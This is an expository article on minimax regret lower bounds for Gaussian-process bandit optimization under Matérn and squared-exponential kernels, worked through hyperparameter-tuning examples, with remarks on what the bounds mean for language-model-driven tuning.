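# Regret lower bounds for Gaussian-process bandits and what they imply for automated machine-learning search

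## Tuning a machine-learning system as a search with noisy trials

A Gaussian-process bandit is a mathematical model of search by trial and error. The goal is to find the highest point of an unknown function when each evaluation takes substantial time or resources and returns the true value plus a random error. Tuning a machine-learning system fits this description, as does adjusting a robot's gait. Regret is the amount by which a search falls short of the best possible value. A regret lower bound is a proof that no method can keep its regret below a certain level on every function in a given class. Language models now propose and run tuning experiments, so these proofs bear on how fast automated AI research can progress.

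### A learning rate, a weight decay and a random seed

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained language models on a fixed set of 200 million tokens (word pieces) of web text. The settings they tuned included the learning rate (the size of each update to the model's weights) and the weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero that limits overfitting). They allowed learning rates of 1 or 3 times a power of ten, and weight decays of zero or 0.1 times a power of two. Starting from a guess, they tried the neighbouring values of each setting, moved to any that did better, and stopped when none did. Each combination they tried required a full training run. For a model with 300 million parameters, the search ended at a learning rate of 0.003, a weight decay of 1.6 and 16 passes over the data. When they repeated the best run five times with new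 random seeds, which fix the initial weights and the order of the data, the final loss had a standard deviation of about 0.0082.

Hold the number of passes at 16, and the example has all the parts of the model. A configuration x is one pair of learning rate and weight decay, so the search space has d = 2 inputs. The objective f(x) is the average score of configuration x over all possible seeds; Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, define the target of hyperparameter search in the same way. (Practitioners minimize a loss and the theory maximizes a score, so f here is the loss with its sign reversed.) A trial is one training run. It returns

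y = f(x) + z,

where z is a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. The searcher sees y and never f(x).

Using one σ for all configurations is an approximation, and it holds best near the optimum, the region that matters most to a search. Lourie and colleagues took eight configurations of an image classifier, from poor to best, and retrained each of them 128 times. Scores near the optimum were normally distributed with constant spread, while the poorer configurations had a larger spread. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) measured seed noise with a standard deviation of 0.0027 for a model of 50 million parameters at its best setting, and up to three times as much at higher learning rates or smaller batches. For a model of 1.5 billion parameters, *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports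 a standard deviation of 0.0002 to 0.003 across three separate samples of training data, depending on the batch size.

These errors are small relative to a loss of about 3, but so are the differences between good configurations. When Ajroldi and colleagues repeated a grid of runs with four seeds, the batch size with the lowest loss moved between 32 and 64. The average of n runs has a standard error of σ/√n, so with σ = 0.0082 it takes about 17 runs of a single configuration to reduce the standard error to 0.002. In general, resolving a difference of size ε takes on the order of σ²/ε² runs of each configuration.

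### Two kinds of regret

After T trials the searcher reports one configuration x̂. If x⋆ is the best configuration, the simple regret is

r = f(x⋆) − f(x̂),

and the cumulative regret adds up the shortfalls of everything the searcher tried on the way:

R_T = [f(x⋆) − f(x₁)] + … + [f(x⋆) − f(x_T)].

Suppose three trials have true shortfalls of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.03. The cumulative regret is their sum, 0.09. The simple regret is 0.01 if the searcher reports the second configuration, but 0.03 if the searcher reports the third because a lucky seed made it look best. The searcher can't compute either regret during the search, since both depend on the unknown f.

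Simple regret is the right measure when only the final model matters. This is the usual case in tuning, where a laboratory discards the bad runs and loses only computing time. Cumulative regret matters when the trials have consequences, as when a website tests advertisements on paying visitors. A searcher who reports one of the T tried configurations at random has an expected simple regret of R_T/T, so small cumulative regret guarantees small expected simple regret. The reverse does not hold, because a method may spend its trials on bad but informative configurations and then report a good one. For a search that accepts a shortfall of ε, the relevant quantity is the number of trials T needed to bring the expected simple regret down to ε.

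### Predicting a configuration that nobody has tried

The search needs some assumption about f, because otherwise a trial at one point would carry no information about any other. The usual assumption is that similar configurations have similar quality, and a Gaussian process (GP) makes this precise. A GP is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. It is specified by a mean function, here zero everywhere, and a kernel k(x, x′), the covariance between the values at x and x′. A large k(x, x′) means that a good score at x is evidence for a good score at x′.

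Take one input, the learning rate on a logarithmic scale, and three trials:

- at 0.0001 the score was −0.5;
- at 0.001 it was 0.8;
- at 0.01 it was 0.2.

The scores are on a scale where an untried configuration has expected value 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise level is 0.1. Let the kernel have the value 0.61 for two learning rates a factor of ten apart and 0.14 for a factor of a hundred. Conditioning the GP on the three results gives, for every other point, a prediction μ(x) and an uncertainty s(x). Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, state the standard formulas:

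μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here y is the vector of the three scores, K is the 3 × 3 matrix of kernel values between the tried points, I is the identity matrix, and k(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and each tried point.

At a learning rate of 0.0032, halfway between the second and third trials, the formula gives a weighted sum of the scores, with weights −0.14, 0.66 and 0.50. The prediction is 0.70, with an uncertainty of 0.16. At 0.1, a factor of ten beyond the last trial, the prediction is −0.34 and the uncertainty is 0.73, not far below its value of 1 before any trial. The second formula does not include the scores y, so the uncertainty depends on where the searcher has looked and not on the results.

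### What the kernel assumes

The kernel in the example is the squared exponential (SE) kernel. With r for the distance between two configurations, it is

k(r) = exp(−r²/2ℓ²).

The length-scale ℓ, one factor of ten in the example, sets the distance over which quality can change appreciably. When ℓ is short, the searcher learns about only a small neighbourhood from each trial.

Functions drawn from a GP with the SE kernel are infinitely smooth, which is a strong thing to believe about a loss surface. The Matérn family has a second parameter, the smoothness ν, to relax it. The general formula contains a Bessel function, but the cases in common use are simple, as Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, set out:

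- ν = 1/2: k(r) = exp(−r/ℓ)
- ν = 3/2: k(r) = (1 + √3 r/ℓ) exp(−√3 r/ℓ)
- ν = 5/2: k(r) = (1 + √5 r/ℓ + 5r²/3ℓ²) exp(−√5 r/ℓ)

As ν goes to infinity, the Matérn kernel becomes the SE kernel. At ν = 1/2, a typical function is a jagged line with no defined slope at almost any point. These two cases differ most at short range. For two configurations a tenth of a length-scale apart, the difference in quality has a standard deviation of 0.10 under the SE kernel and 0.44 under the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2, so a rough function can vary more, unobserved, between two neighbouring trials.

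Each kernel also defines a set of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which consists of weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred on different points, together with the limits of such sums. The RKHS norm ‖f‖ measures the size of a function f in this space, and it is large if f takes large values or is rough. When k(x, x) = 1, a bound ‖f‖ ≤ B implies that f never exceeds B in absolute value, and it also limits how rough f can be.

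A Fourier transform shows how. It writes f as a mixture of waves, with F(ω) the strength of the wave at frequency ω. Kanagawa and colleagues give the norm, for kernels that depend only on x − x′, as

‖f‖² = c ∫ |F(ω)|² / S(ω) dω,

where S is the Fourier transform of the kernel and c a constant. The factor 1/S(ω) acts as a price per unit of wave at frequency ω. For the Matérn kernel the price is proportional to (2ν/ℓ² + |ω|²)^(ν + d/2), a power of the frequency. For the SE kernel it is proportional to exp(ℓ²|ω|²/2). With two inputs and ν = 5/2, going from frequency 4/ℓ to 8/ℓ makes waves about 64 times as expensive under the Matérn kernel, and about 26 billion times under the SE kernel. A function with a fixed budget B can therefore afford a narrow peak only if the peak is low, and the SE kernel is far stricter about it.

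### A random function or a fixed one

There are two ways to turn this into an assumption about f. In the Bayesian setting, f is a random draw from a GP with a known kernel, and a guarantee holds on average over draws or for nearly all of them. In the frequentist setting, f is a fixed function known only to satisfy ‖f‖ ≤ B, and a guarantee must hold for every such function. *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher, 2017) uses the frequentist setting, with each input rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as do most later papers on lower bounds.

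Neither of the two assumptions includes the other. Srinivas and colleagues point out that, for the usual kernels, a function drawn from a GP has infinite RKHS norm with probability one because random draws are rougher than anything in the RKHS. Kanagawa and colleagues note, however, that under suitable conditions the draws belong to a slightly larger space of slightly rougher functions.

The frequentist reading is more natural for tuning, because the loss surface of a given model on given data is a single fixed function rather than a random draw. Its guarantees are pessimistic because they must cover the worst function of norm at most B, and in practice nobody knows B. A searcher can still use the GP to compute μ(x) and s(x) without assuming that the loss surface was drawn from it. In the noise-free case, s(x) is the largest error the prediction at x can have for any function of norm at most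 1, so for a function of norm at most B, the true value lies within B·s(x) of the prediction.

### One round of GP-UCB

The best-known method built on these predictions is the Gaussian process upper confidence bound rule, GP-UCB, which Srinivas and colleagues introduced. In each round the searcher computes an optimistic estimate μ(x) + m·s(x) for every configuration, with some multiplier m, and runs the trial where this estimate is highest. With m = 2, the three trials above give:

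| Learning rate | Prediction μ | Uncertainty s | Optimistic estimate μ + 2s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00032 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| 0.001 (already tried) | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| 0.0032 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | −0.34 | 0.73 | 1.11 |

The last column is calculated from the unrounded figures. Of these four candidates, the rule picks 0.1 for the next trial, despite its having the worst prediction, because so little is known there. With m = 1.5 it would pick 0.0032. An engineer might leave 0.1 out of the search because training often breaks down at that learning rate, but the rule doesn't account for this unless somebody builds it in. After the trial, the searcher adds the new score to the data, recomputes μ and s, and starts the next round.

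Choosing the configuration with the highest optimistic estimate makes regret easy to bound. Suppose the true value of every configuration lies within m·s(x) of its prediction. Then the chosen configuration's optimistic estimate is at least f(x⋆), and its true value is at most 2m·s(x) below that estimate. The trial's shortfall from f(x⋆) is therefore at most 2m·s(x), so either the configuration was good, or its uncertainty was large and the trial reduced it. Adding up these shortfalls over T rounds gives a bound on cumulative regret.

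The multiplier must be large enough for the supposition to hold. Iwazaki (2025), in *Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound Achieves Nearly Optimal Regret*, sets it to B when trials have no noise. With noise, it must be larger and grow with the number of trials, and the values used in proofs tend to be conservative. Srinivas and colleagues got better results in experiments on synthetic functions when they divided the theoretical value of m² by 5.

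### Upper bounds, lower bounds and every possible method

The calculation for GP-UCB gives an upper bound on its regret that holds for every function in the class. A lower bound states that every method has at least a certain expected regret on some function in the class. That function can depend on the method, because no single function is hard for all methods. For any given f, some method happens to report x⋆ without a single trial, though it fails badly on other functions. A minimax lower bound limits how small the worst-case regret of even the best method can be. If an upper bound for some method matches it, no other method can do substantially better in the worst case.

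Both kinds of result usually leave out constant factors. T = O(1/ε²) means that, once ε is small enough, T is at most some constant times 1/ε², and T = Ω(1/ε²) means that T is at least some constant times 1/ε². These constants do not depend on ε, but they may depend on the kernel and on d, and they are often not computed. A bound of this form can therefore show that halving the acceptable shortfall ε at least quadruples the number of trials the bound requires, but not that a particular search needs 200 runs.

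The lower bound covers even methods that nobody has invented yet, because the proofs define a method as any rule, random or not, that takes the configurations and scores so far and returns the next configuration, and at the end a final choice. The rule may use unlimited computation between trials. If two functions differ only in a small region and the trials have all fallen elsewhere, the scores have the same distribution under both functions, so no computation on the scores can determine which function produced them. A language model that reads the earlier configurations and scores as text and writes out the next configuration is such a rule, so the bound covers it just as it covers GP-UCB or random guessing.

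What the model learned before the first trial is part of the search rule, so it can help enormously on a particular f without improving the worst case. Prior knowledge can also mislead. For example, the customary weight decay in language-model training is 0.1, but Kim and colleagues found that the best value for their 300-million-parameter model was 16 times as large. A searcher can avoid the bound in two ways. If the searcher knows for certain that f belongs to a narrower class, the theorem for the wider class no longer applies, and a weaker bound may apply instead. If a trial returns more than one noisy score, such as a whole training curve or an error message that shows why a run failed, the searcher has information that the bandit model leaves out.

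## How the lower bound is proved by hiding a small peak

Scarlett and colleagues build their lower bound on a large family of functions, each nearly flat except for one low, narrow peak in a different place. The searcher has to find the peak, but because it is low, even a score from its top looks much like noise. The number of trials must therefore be at least on the order of the number of possible peak locations times the number of trials needed to check one. Bull used a similar family in 2011 for trials without noise.

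### Many places for one peak

Fix the acceptable shortfall ε. The construction starts from a single function g, the bump, which has its maximum of 2ε at the origin and drops below ε once any coordinate is more than w/2 from zero. The width w stays open for now. Shift the bump so that its peak sits on each point of a grid with spacing w, and crop whatever sticks out of the box. The result is a set of

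M = (1/w)^d

functions f₁, …, f_M, with M rounded down to a whole number. With two inputs and w = 0.1 there are 100 of them. The grid also divides the box into M cells, one around each peak.

Every f_m has a best value of 2ε. A configuration therefore falls short by at most ε only if its value is at least ε, which happens only inside cell m. No configuration is good enough for two of the functions, and a searcher who reports a good enough one has in effect named m. (The half-width w/2 comes from Cai and Scarlett (2020), in *On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*. Scarlett and colleagues wrote w, which would let neighbouring peaks overlap, but the difference affects only constant factors.)

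Suppose m is drawn uniformly at random from its M possible values. If a method's average regret over m is at least ε, then its regret is at least ε for at least one f_m. It is therefore enough to bound the average, without identifying which function is hard for each method.

### How narrow the peak can be

A smaller w leaves more places to hide the peak, which makes the bound stronger, so w should be as small as possible. The RKHS norm limits how small it can be, because the theorem covers f_m only if ‖f_m‖ ≤ B. Shifting a function leaves its norm unchanged and cropping cannot increase it, so it is enough to check that ‖g‖ ≤ B.

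The limit on w follows from the Fourier formula for the norm, with its price for each frequency. Scarlett and colleagues use a bump that contains only frequencies up to c/w, for some constant c. These frequencies fill a ball with a volume of order w^(−d), and the strength of each wave is of order εw^d. For the Matérn kernel the highest price is of order w^(−(2ν+d)). Multiplying the three gives, apart from constants,

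‖g‖² ≈ (εw^d)² × w^(−d) × w^(−(2ν+d)) = ε² w^(−2ν).

The norm is about ε/w^ν, and it stays within B as long as w is at least of order (ε/B)^(1/ν). The number of hiding places is then

M ≈ (B/ε)^(d/ν).

A lower peak can be narrower, by an amount that depends on the smoothness ν. Halving the height allows the width to shrink to a quarter of its original value when ν = 1/2, but only to about 76% of it when ν = 5/2.

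For the SE kernel the highest price is of order exp(c²ℓ²/2w²), which outgrows any power of 1/w. Setting ε·exp(c²ℓ²/4w²) equal to B and solving for w gives

w ≈ (cℓ/2) / √log(B/ε),

and M is of order (log(B/ε))^(d/2). This width hardly reacts to ε. When B/ε rises from 500 to 1,000, the SE bump narrows by about 5%, while a Matérn bump with ν = 3/2 narrows by 37%.

### Why the SE bump has tails

Bull's bumps were exactly zero outside a small ball, so a trial anywhere else carried no information about them. Under the SE kernel, however, such a function has an infinite norm. For the norm to be finite, the strengths of the function's waves must fall off about as fast as exp(−ℓ²|ω|²/4). That makes the function analytic, so its values in any small region determine it everywhere, and if it is zero throughout one region, it is zero throughout the box.

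Scarlett and colleagues get around this by starting from the Fourier transform. In suitable units of frequency ξ they set it to

H(ξ) = exp(−1/(1 − |ξ|²)) for |ξ| < 1, and zero otherwise,

and take the bump to be a rescaled copy of the function that has this transform. The integral for the norm now stops at a finite frequency, so it is finite however steeply the price rises.

The resulting bump has tails that extend across the whole box and are negative in places, so a trial in any cell gives a little information about every f_m. Because H is infinitely smooth, the tails shrink faster than any power of the distance. This decay ensures that, within any one cell, the squared heights of all M bumps add up to at most a constant times ε². One trial therefore gives no more information, up to that constant, than a trial on a single peak.

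Iwazaki (2026), in *Tighter Regret Lower Bound for Gaussian Process Bandits with Squared Exponential*, constructs narrower SE bumps on the surface of a sphere, where a wave with n oscillations has an RKHS norm of roughly exp(n log n). In the Fourier calculation, the exponent grows as n². The smaller norms allow a width of order log log(B/ε)/log(B/ε), well below 1/√log(B/ε) when ε is small. *Lower Bounds on Regret* therefore understates the difficulty for the SE kernel, and *Maximum effective dimension and information gain* (2026) tentatively attributes this to that paper's use of Fourier transforms. Ma and Scarlett (2026), in *A General Ω̃(√(Tγ_T)) Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits*, improve the SE bound on the box but obtain the same Matérn bound as *Lower Bounds on Regret*, up to constants.

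### Telling a low peak from noise

The number of trials needed to notice a peak of height 2ε depends on how easily observations with the peak can be distinguished from observations without it. The usual measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two probability distributions, which is the average, over data drawn from one distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of its density to the other's. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to distinguish. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, it equals the squared difference of their means divided by 2σ².

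A trial at the top of the peak has mean 2ε, compared with 0 if the function is flat, so one trial adds at most (2ε)²/(2σ²) = 2ε²/σ² to the total divergence D. These contributions add up even when the searcher uses all earlier scores to choose each trial, so D is at most 2nε²/σ² after n trials near the peak.

By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities of any event under the two functions, such as "the searcher reports a configuration in cell m", differ by at most √(D/2), which here equals (ε/σ)√n. With ε = 0.002 and σ = 0.0082, a single trial on the peak can shift the probability of any report by at most 0.24. The limit reaches 1 only at n = σ²/ε², or about 17 trials, which matches the calculation from the standard error.

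### From one peak to the whole box

Run any method on the flat function f = 0. Its scores are pure noise. The method may favour some cells, but T trials over M cells still come to T/M per cell on average, and the chance that the final report lies in a given cell is 1/M on average. Now replace the flat function with f_m, and suppose for simplicity that each bump is zero outside its own cell. Averaged over m, the divergence is at most 2ε²T/(σ²M), and the probability of reporting a configuration in the right cell is at most

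1/M + (ε/σ)√(T/M).

If M is large and T is far below Mσ²/ε², both terms are small and the searcher usually misses the peak. Adaptive strategies do not change this, because the surface is flat away from the peak and the scores don't help them choose where to look next until some trials land near the peak.

With the tails included, Scarlett and colleagues find that the average simple regret is at least

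ε [2 − C/M − C(ε/σ)√(T/M)]

for some constant C. When ε/B is small enough, M is so large that C/M is at most 1/2, and the regret then stays at ε or above for every T up to Mσ²/(4C²ε²). Inserting the value of M for the Matérn kernel gives the theorem. Any method whose expected simple regret is at most ε on every function with ‖f‖ ≤ B needs

T = Ω( (σ²/ε²) (B/ε)^(d/ν) )

trials. The factor σ²/ε² is the cost of checking one place, and (B/ε)^(d/ν) is the number of places.

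### Choosing the peak to maximize cumulative regret

The cumulative-regret problem has no target ε, so whoever constructs the hard functions can choose the height of the peak. A higher peak adds more regret each time the searcher misses it, but the searcher also finds it sooner. Regret is therefore greatest with the highest peak that can stay hidden for all T trials.

The argument is nearly the same as before: when T is at most of order Mσ²/ε², the average cumulative regret is at least Tε. Taking T as large as this allows, with the Matérn value of M, gives

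T ≈ σ²B^(d/ν) / ε^(2+d/ν).

Solving for ε shows that it shrinks as T^(−ν/(2ν+d)), and multiplying by T gives a cumulative regret of order T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)). With one input and ν = 3/2, the exponent is 0.625, so running ten times as many trials multiplies the bound by about 4.2.

The SE calculation needs one more step, because M contains log(B/ε) and ε is itself the unknown. Scarlett and colleagues show that log(B/ε) is of the same order as log(B²T/σ²) and substitute that. Their results, without constants, are:

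| | Matérn kernel | SE kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the bump | (ε/B)^(1/ν) | 1/√log(B/ε) |
| Number of bumps M | (B/ε)^(d/ν) | (log(B/ε))^(d/2) |
| Trials for simple regret ε | (σ²/ε²)(B/ε)^(d/ν) | (σ²/ε²)(log(B/ε))^(d/2) |
| Cumulative regret after T trials | B^(d/(2ν+d)) σ^(2ν/(2ν+d)) T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)) | √(Tσ²(log(B²T/σ²))^(d/2)) |

The last row also requires σ/B to be at most a small multiple of √T. This mild condition ensures that the chosen ε is small relative to B, and it keeps the formula from exceeding the trivial limit of 2B regret per trial, which holds for every function in the class.

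SE exponents may differ between papers. In the current version of their paper, Scarlett and colleagues corrected several exponents that had been off by a factor of two. An appendix to Cai and Scarlett's paper still gives the SE bound on cumulative regret with d in place of d/2.

### Requiring the search to succeed more often

Pinsker's inequality gives no information once the divergence reaches 2, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Scarlett and colleagues can extend their result from average regret to searches that must succeed with any fixed probability above 3/4, but the bound is then the same, up to constants, whether the required probability is 80% or 99.9%.

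Cai and Scarlett remove this limitation with a different change of measure, the general name for arguments that carry a probability from one possible function over to another. They adapt a lemma that Kaufmann and colleagues had proved for bandits with a finite number of options. Take two functions f and f′ and any event A that depends on the trials and their scores. If A has probability at least 1 − δ under f and at most δ under f′, with δ below 1/3, then

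E[N₁]·D₁ + … + E[N_M]·D_M ≥ log(1/(2.4δ)).

Here E[N_j] is the expected number of trials in cell j when f is the true function, and D_j is the largest divergence between a score under f and a score under f′ in that cell. The lemma holds because processing data cannot increase a divergence, so the scores must distinguish f from f′ at least as well as the event A does. The divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability 1 − δ and one that lands heads with probability δ grows without limit as δ approaches zero.

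The proof uses two functions, f = f_m and f′ = f_m + 2f_k, where k is any cell other than m. The function f′ keeps the peak of height 2ε in cell m and adds one of height 4ε in cell k, so a reported point that is good enough for f is never good enough for f′. To keep f′ within the norm bound B, f_m and f_k must each have a norm of at most B/3. The two functions are almost identical away from cell k, so only trials in or near that cell can distinguish them.

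Suppose f_m is the true function and the searcher finds its peak on the first trial. The searcher must still use trials to check each of the other M − 1 cells, because any one of them could contain a peak twice as high.

Under the Matérn kernel the bumps can vanish outside their own cells, as Bull's did, and the constants become explicit. The divergence D_k is at most (4ε)²/2σ² = 8ε²/σ², and adding up the trials in the other cells gives

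T ≥ (M − 1) · (σ²/8ε²) · log(1/(2.4δ)).

This proof improves on the earlier one by adding the factor log(1/δ), which shows that a search required to fail less often needs more trials. In the bound on cumulative regret, the same change replaces σ² with σ² log(1/δ), with a small adjustment inside the logarithm for the SE kernel. The argument also covers a searcher who decides during the search when to stop. The right-hand side then bounds the expected number of trials.

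These results also imply bounds on expected regret that differ only in their constants. Iwazaki argues that if the expected simple regret is at most ε, then the regret exceeds 6ε with probability at most 1/6, so the theorem applies with 6ε in place of ε and δ = 1/6.

### A learning rate with 36 possible peaks

Suppose an engineer tunes only the learning rate, between 0.00001 and 0.1, on a logarithmic scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The kernel is Matérn with ν = 3/2 and length-scale ℓ = 0.25, which corresponds to a factor of ten in the learning rate, and B = 1. The noise is σ = 0.0082, the spread between random seeds that Kim and colleagues measured. The engineer will accept a shortfall of ε = 0.002 in the loss.

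One period of a raised cosine makes a convenient bump:

g(x) = ε(1 + cos(2πx/w)) for |x| ≤ w/2, and zero elsewhere.

It has height 2ε and is back down to ε at a distance of w/4. For this kernel and one input, the norm has an explicit form. With λ = √3/ℓ it is

‖g‖² = (1/4λ³) ∫ [g″(x)² + 2λ²g′(x)² + λ⁴g(x)²] dx.

The norm is 0.331 at w = 1/36, just under the permitted B/3, but rises to 0.345 at w = 1/37, which exceeds the limit. The interval therefore holds M = 36 bumps, each covering a factor of 1.29 in the learning rate. One of them runs from about 0.0028 to 0.0036, and its peak improves the loss by 0.004 over everything outside that range.

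To succeed 95% of the time on every function in the class, any method needs at least

35 × (0.0082²/(8 × 0.002²)) × log(1/0.12) ≈ 156

trials, or about 4.5 in each wrong cell. The same calculation for other targets gives:

| Acceptable shortfall ε | Width w | Bumps M | Trials needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.045 | 22 | 24 |
| 0.002 | 0.028 | 36 | 156 |
| 0.001 | 0.018 | 57 | 998 |
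| 0.0005 | 0.011 | 91 | 6,416 |

In the lower rows, each halving of ε multiplies the bound by about 6.4. The theorem gives a factor of 2^(2+2/3), or 6.35, which is the product of 4 for the extra repetitions needed for a lower peak and 1.59 for the extra hiding places. Raising the success rate from 95% to 99.9% at ε = 0.002 raises the bound from 156 to 444.

The formula gives a weak bound when the peak is high relative to the noise. At ε = 0.01 there is room for 12 bumps, but the formula gives a lower bound of only 2 trials because it counts only the difficulty that noise creates. Even with exact scores, two trials could hardly rule out 12 possible locations for the peak.

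The constants are also loose. If the engineer knew in advance that the loss surface was one of the 36 bumps, they could run the centre of every cell about 66 times and report the one with the best average. This would succeed 95% of the time and take roughly 2,400 trials, so the minimum number of trials for this family of functions lies between 156 and 2,400. An adaptive method that drops poor cells early would need fewer than 2,400.

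### What the proof assumes

The theorems of Scarlett and colleagues, and the versions by Cai and Scarlett, rest on the following conditions:

- The kernel is fixed, and the method may know it, including ν and ℓ. A method without this knowledge faces at least as hard a problem, so the bound covers it as well.
- The search space is the box [0, 1]^d, with every input continuous. The number of inputs d, the smoothness ν and the length-scale ℓ stay constant while ε shrinks, and the hidden constants depend on all three.
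- The noise is normally distributed, independent from trial to trial, and has the same σ at every configuration.
- A trial returns the noisy value of f at one configuration and nothing else.
- The ratio ε/B is small enough for many bumps to fit into the box. If a searcher accepts a large shortfall, the permitted bumps are so wide that there may be only a handful of places to check.

A lower bound concerns the worst case, so it still holds if the class of functions is larger or the searcher has less information. Knowing that f belongs to a narrower class weakens the bound only if this rules out some of the hard functions, which are flat nearly everywhere and have a single narrow peak at an arbitrary spot. Scarlett and colleagues note that a random draw from a Gaussian process is extremely unlikely to look like this, and they expect the best achievable regret in the Bayesian setting may grow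 much more slowly.

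## How the number of trials grows with dimension and falls with smoothness

When the noise level σ and the norm bound B are fixed, Scarlett and colleagues' lower bound on the number of trials for the Matérn kernel grows as (1/ε)^(2+d/ν), where ε is the acceptable shortfall. Halving ε multiplies the bound by 2^(2+d/ν). A factor of 4 comes from the extra repetitions needed to average out noise, and a factor of 2^(d/ν) comes from the larger number of places where the optimum could be.

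### The cost of halving the shortfall

The multiplier depends heavily on both the number of inputs and the smoothness:

| Inputs d | ν = 5/2 | ν = 3/2 | ν = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 10 | 64 |
| 5 | 16 | 40 | 4,096 |
| 14 | 194 | 2,580 | 1.1 billion |
| 20 | 1,024 | 41,285 | 4.4 trillion |

The last row is a realistic case, since Iwazaki notes that practitioners commonly consider these methods suitable for up to about 20 inputs. A tenfold cut in the shortfall raises the bound far more than a halving does. With ν = 5/2, the tenfold cut multiplies the bound by 10,000 for 5 inputs, by 40 million for 14 and by 10 billion for 20.

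By the same formula, the worst-case simple regret falls at best as T^(−ν/(2ν+d)). With ν = 5/2, ten times as many trials shrink it by a factor of about 2.3 for 2 inputs, 1.8 for 5, 1.35 for 14 and 1.26 for 20. With ν = 1/2 and 14 inputs, the factor is 1.08. For comparison, ten times as many repetitions of a single configuration shrink the standard error of its average score by a factor of 3.2.

Written out with B and σ, and without constants, the regret is

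r ≈ B^(d/(2ν+d)) × (σ/√T)^(2ν/(2ν+d)).

This bound is a weighted geometric mean of B and σ/√T, with weights in the ratio d to 2ν. B limits how far apart the scores of good and bad configurations can be, and σ/√T is the standard error from running every trial on one configuration. For ν = 5/2 and 2 inputs, the standard error has 71% of the weight, so the search behaves much like ordinary averaging. For 14 inputs it has only 26%, and the regret stays close to the scale set by B however many trials the searcher can run.

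### Why d and ν enter as a ratio

The shorter a bump is, the narrower it can be in each of the d directions, but greater smoothness ν limits how narrow. Multiplying both d and ν by the same factor leaves the exponent unchanged, so a search over 10 inputs with ν = 5 has the same exponent as one over 2 inputs with ν = 1.

Repeating trials to average out noise contributes 2 to the exponent, and the number of places the optimum could be contributes d/ν. The two contributions are equal when d = 2ν, which is 5 inputs for ν = 5/2 but only one for ν = 1/2. Noise accounts for most of the growth in the number of trials when d is smaller than 2ν, and the size of the space does when d is larger.

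The ratio d/ν also determines how much an error in B changes the bound. Doubling B while keeping ε fixed multiplies the bound by 2^(d/ν). For ν = 5/2, this factor is 4 with 5 inputs and about 49 with 14.

For a fixed shortfall, the bound grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Ignoring constants, each additional input multiplies it by (B/ε)^(1/ν). When B/ε = 500, this factor is about 12 for ν = 5/2 and 250,000 for ν = 1/2.

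### The SE kernel at 20 inputs

Under the SE kernel, dimension enters only through a power of a logarithm. The bound of Scarlett and colleagues is (σ²/ε²)(log(B/ε))^(d/2), so halving ε multiplies the bound by a factor that approaches 4 as ε goes to zero, for any number of inputs. Dimension still matters at larger ε. When halving ε raises B/ε from 500 to 1,000, the SE bound grows by a factor of 4.4 for 2 inputs, 5.2 for 5, 8.4 for 14 and 11.5 for 20. The Matérn bound with ν = 5/2 and 20 inputs grows by a factor of 1,024.

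But 11.5 is still nearly three times 4, and the gap closes extremely slowly. Over a short range of ε, the SE bound behaves like a power of 1/ε with exponent

2 + d / (2 log(B/ε)).

At B/ε = 500 and d = 20, the exponent is 3.6, the same as for a Matérn kernel with ν of about 12. The exponent comes within 0.1 of its limit only when log(B/ε) reaches 100, which means a shortfall of about 10^(−43) times B, far smaller than the target in any tuning problem.

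The logarithmic factor is also large. At B/ε = 500 it is about 6 for 2 inputs, 96 for 5 and 86 million for 20, and the sharper SE bounds of 2026 raise its exponent from d/2 to nearly d. Extreme smoothness changes how fast the number of trials grows as the target tightens, but a search over 20 inputs still takes a very large number of them.

### The same rates without a kernel

A reader might suspect that these exponents reflect the Gaussian-process model more than the search problem. Work on ordinary smoothness classes suggests otherwise. A function has Hölder smoothness α, for α up to 1, if

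|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L |x − y|^α

for some constant L and every pair of points. At α = 1 this is a limit on the slope. For larger α, the function must have derivatives up to order l, the largest whole number below α, and those of order l must satisfy the same inequality with α − l as the exponent. An isolated peak of height ε then needs a width of at least order (ε/L)^(1/α). This is the relation between height and width that the Matérn norm imposes, with α in place of ν.

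The best possible cumulative regret over this class is of order T^((α+d)/(2α+d)), apart from logarithmic factors. Liu, Wang and Singh (2020), in *Smooth Bandit Optimization*, reached this rate for α above 1 with a method called UCB-Meta. It works in four steps:

1. Divide the box into n equal cubes.
2. In each cube, approximate f by a polynomial. The error is at most of order n^(−α/d), because a smooth function stays close to its Taylor expansion over a short distance.
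3. Run a separate search in each cube that treats f as this polynomial and allows for the error.
4. In every round, pick the cube with the highest optimistic estimate and take one step of its search.

The two main parts of the regret are about √(Tn), from learning the function in n cubes, and about T·n^(−α/d), from the polynomial error. They balance when n is about T^(d/(2α+d)), which gives regret of about T^((α+d)/(2α+d)). A method that samples at random inside each cube does no better than T^((d+1)/(d+2)), however smooth the function is. With 2 inputs and α = 5/2, the exponents are 0.64 for UCB-Meta and 0.75 for random sampling.

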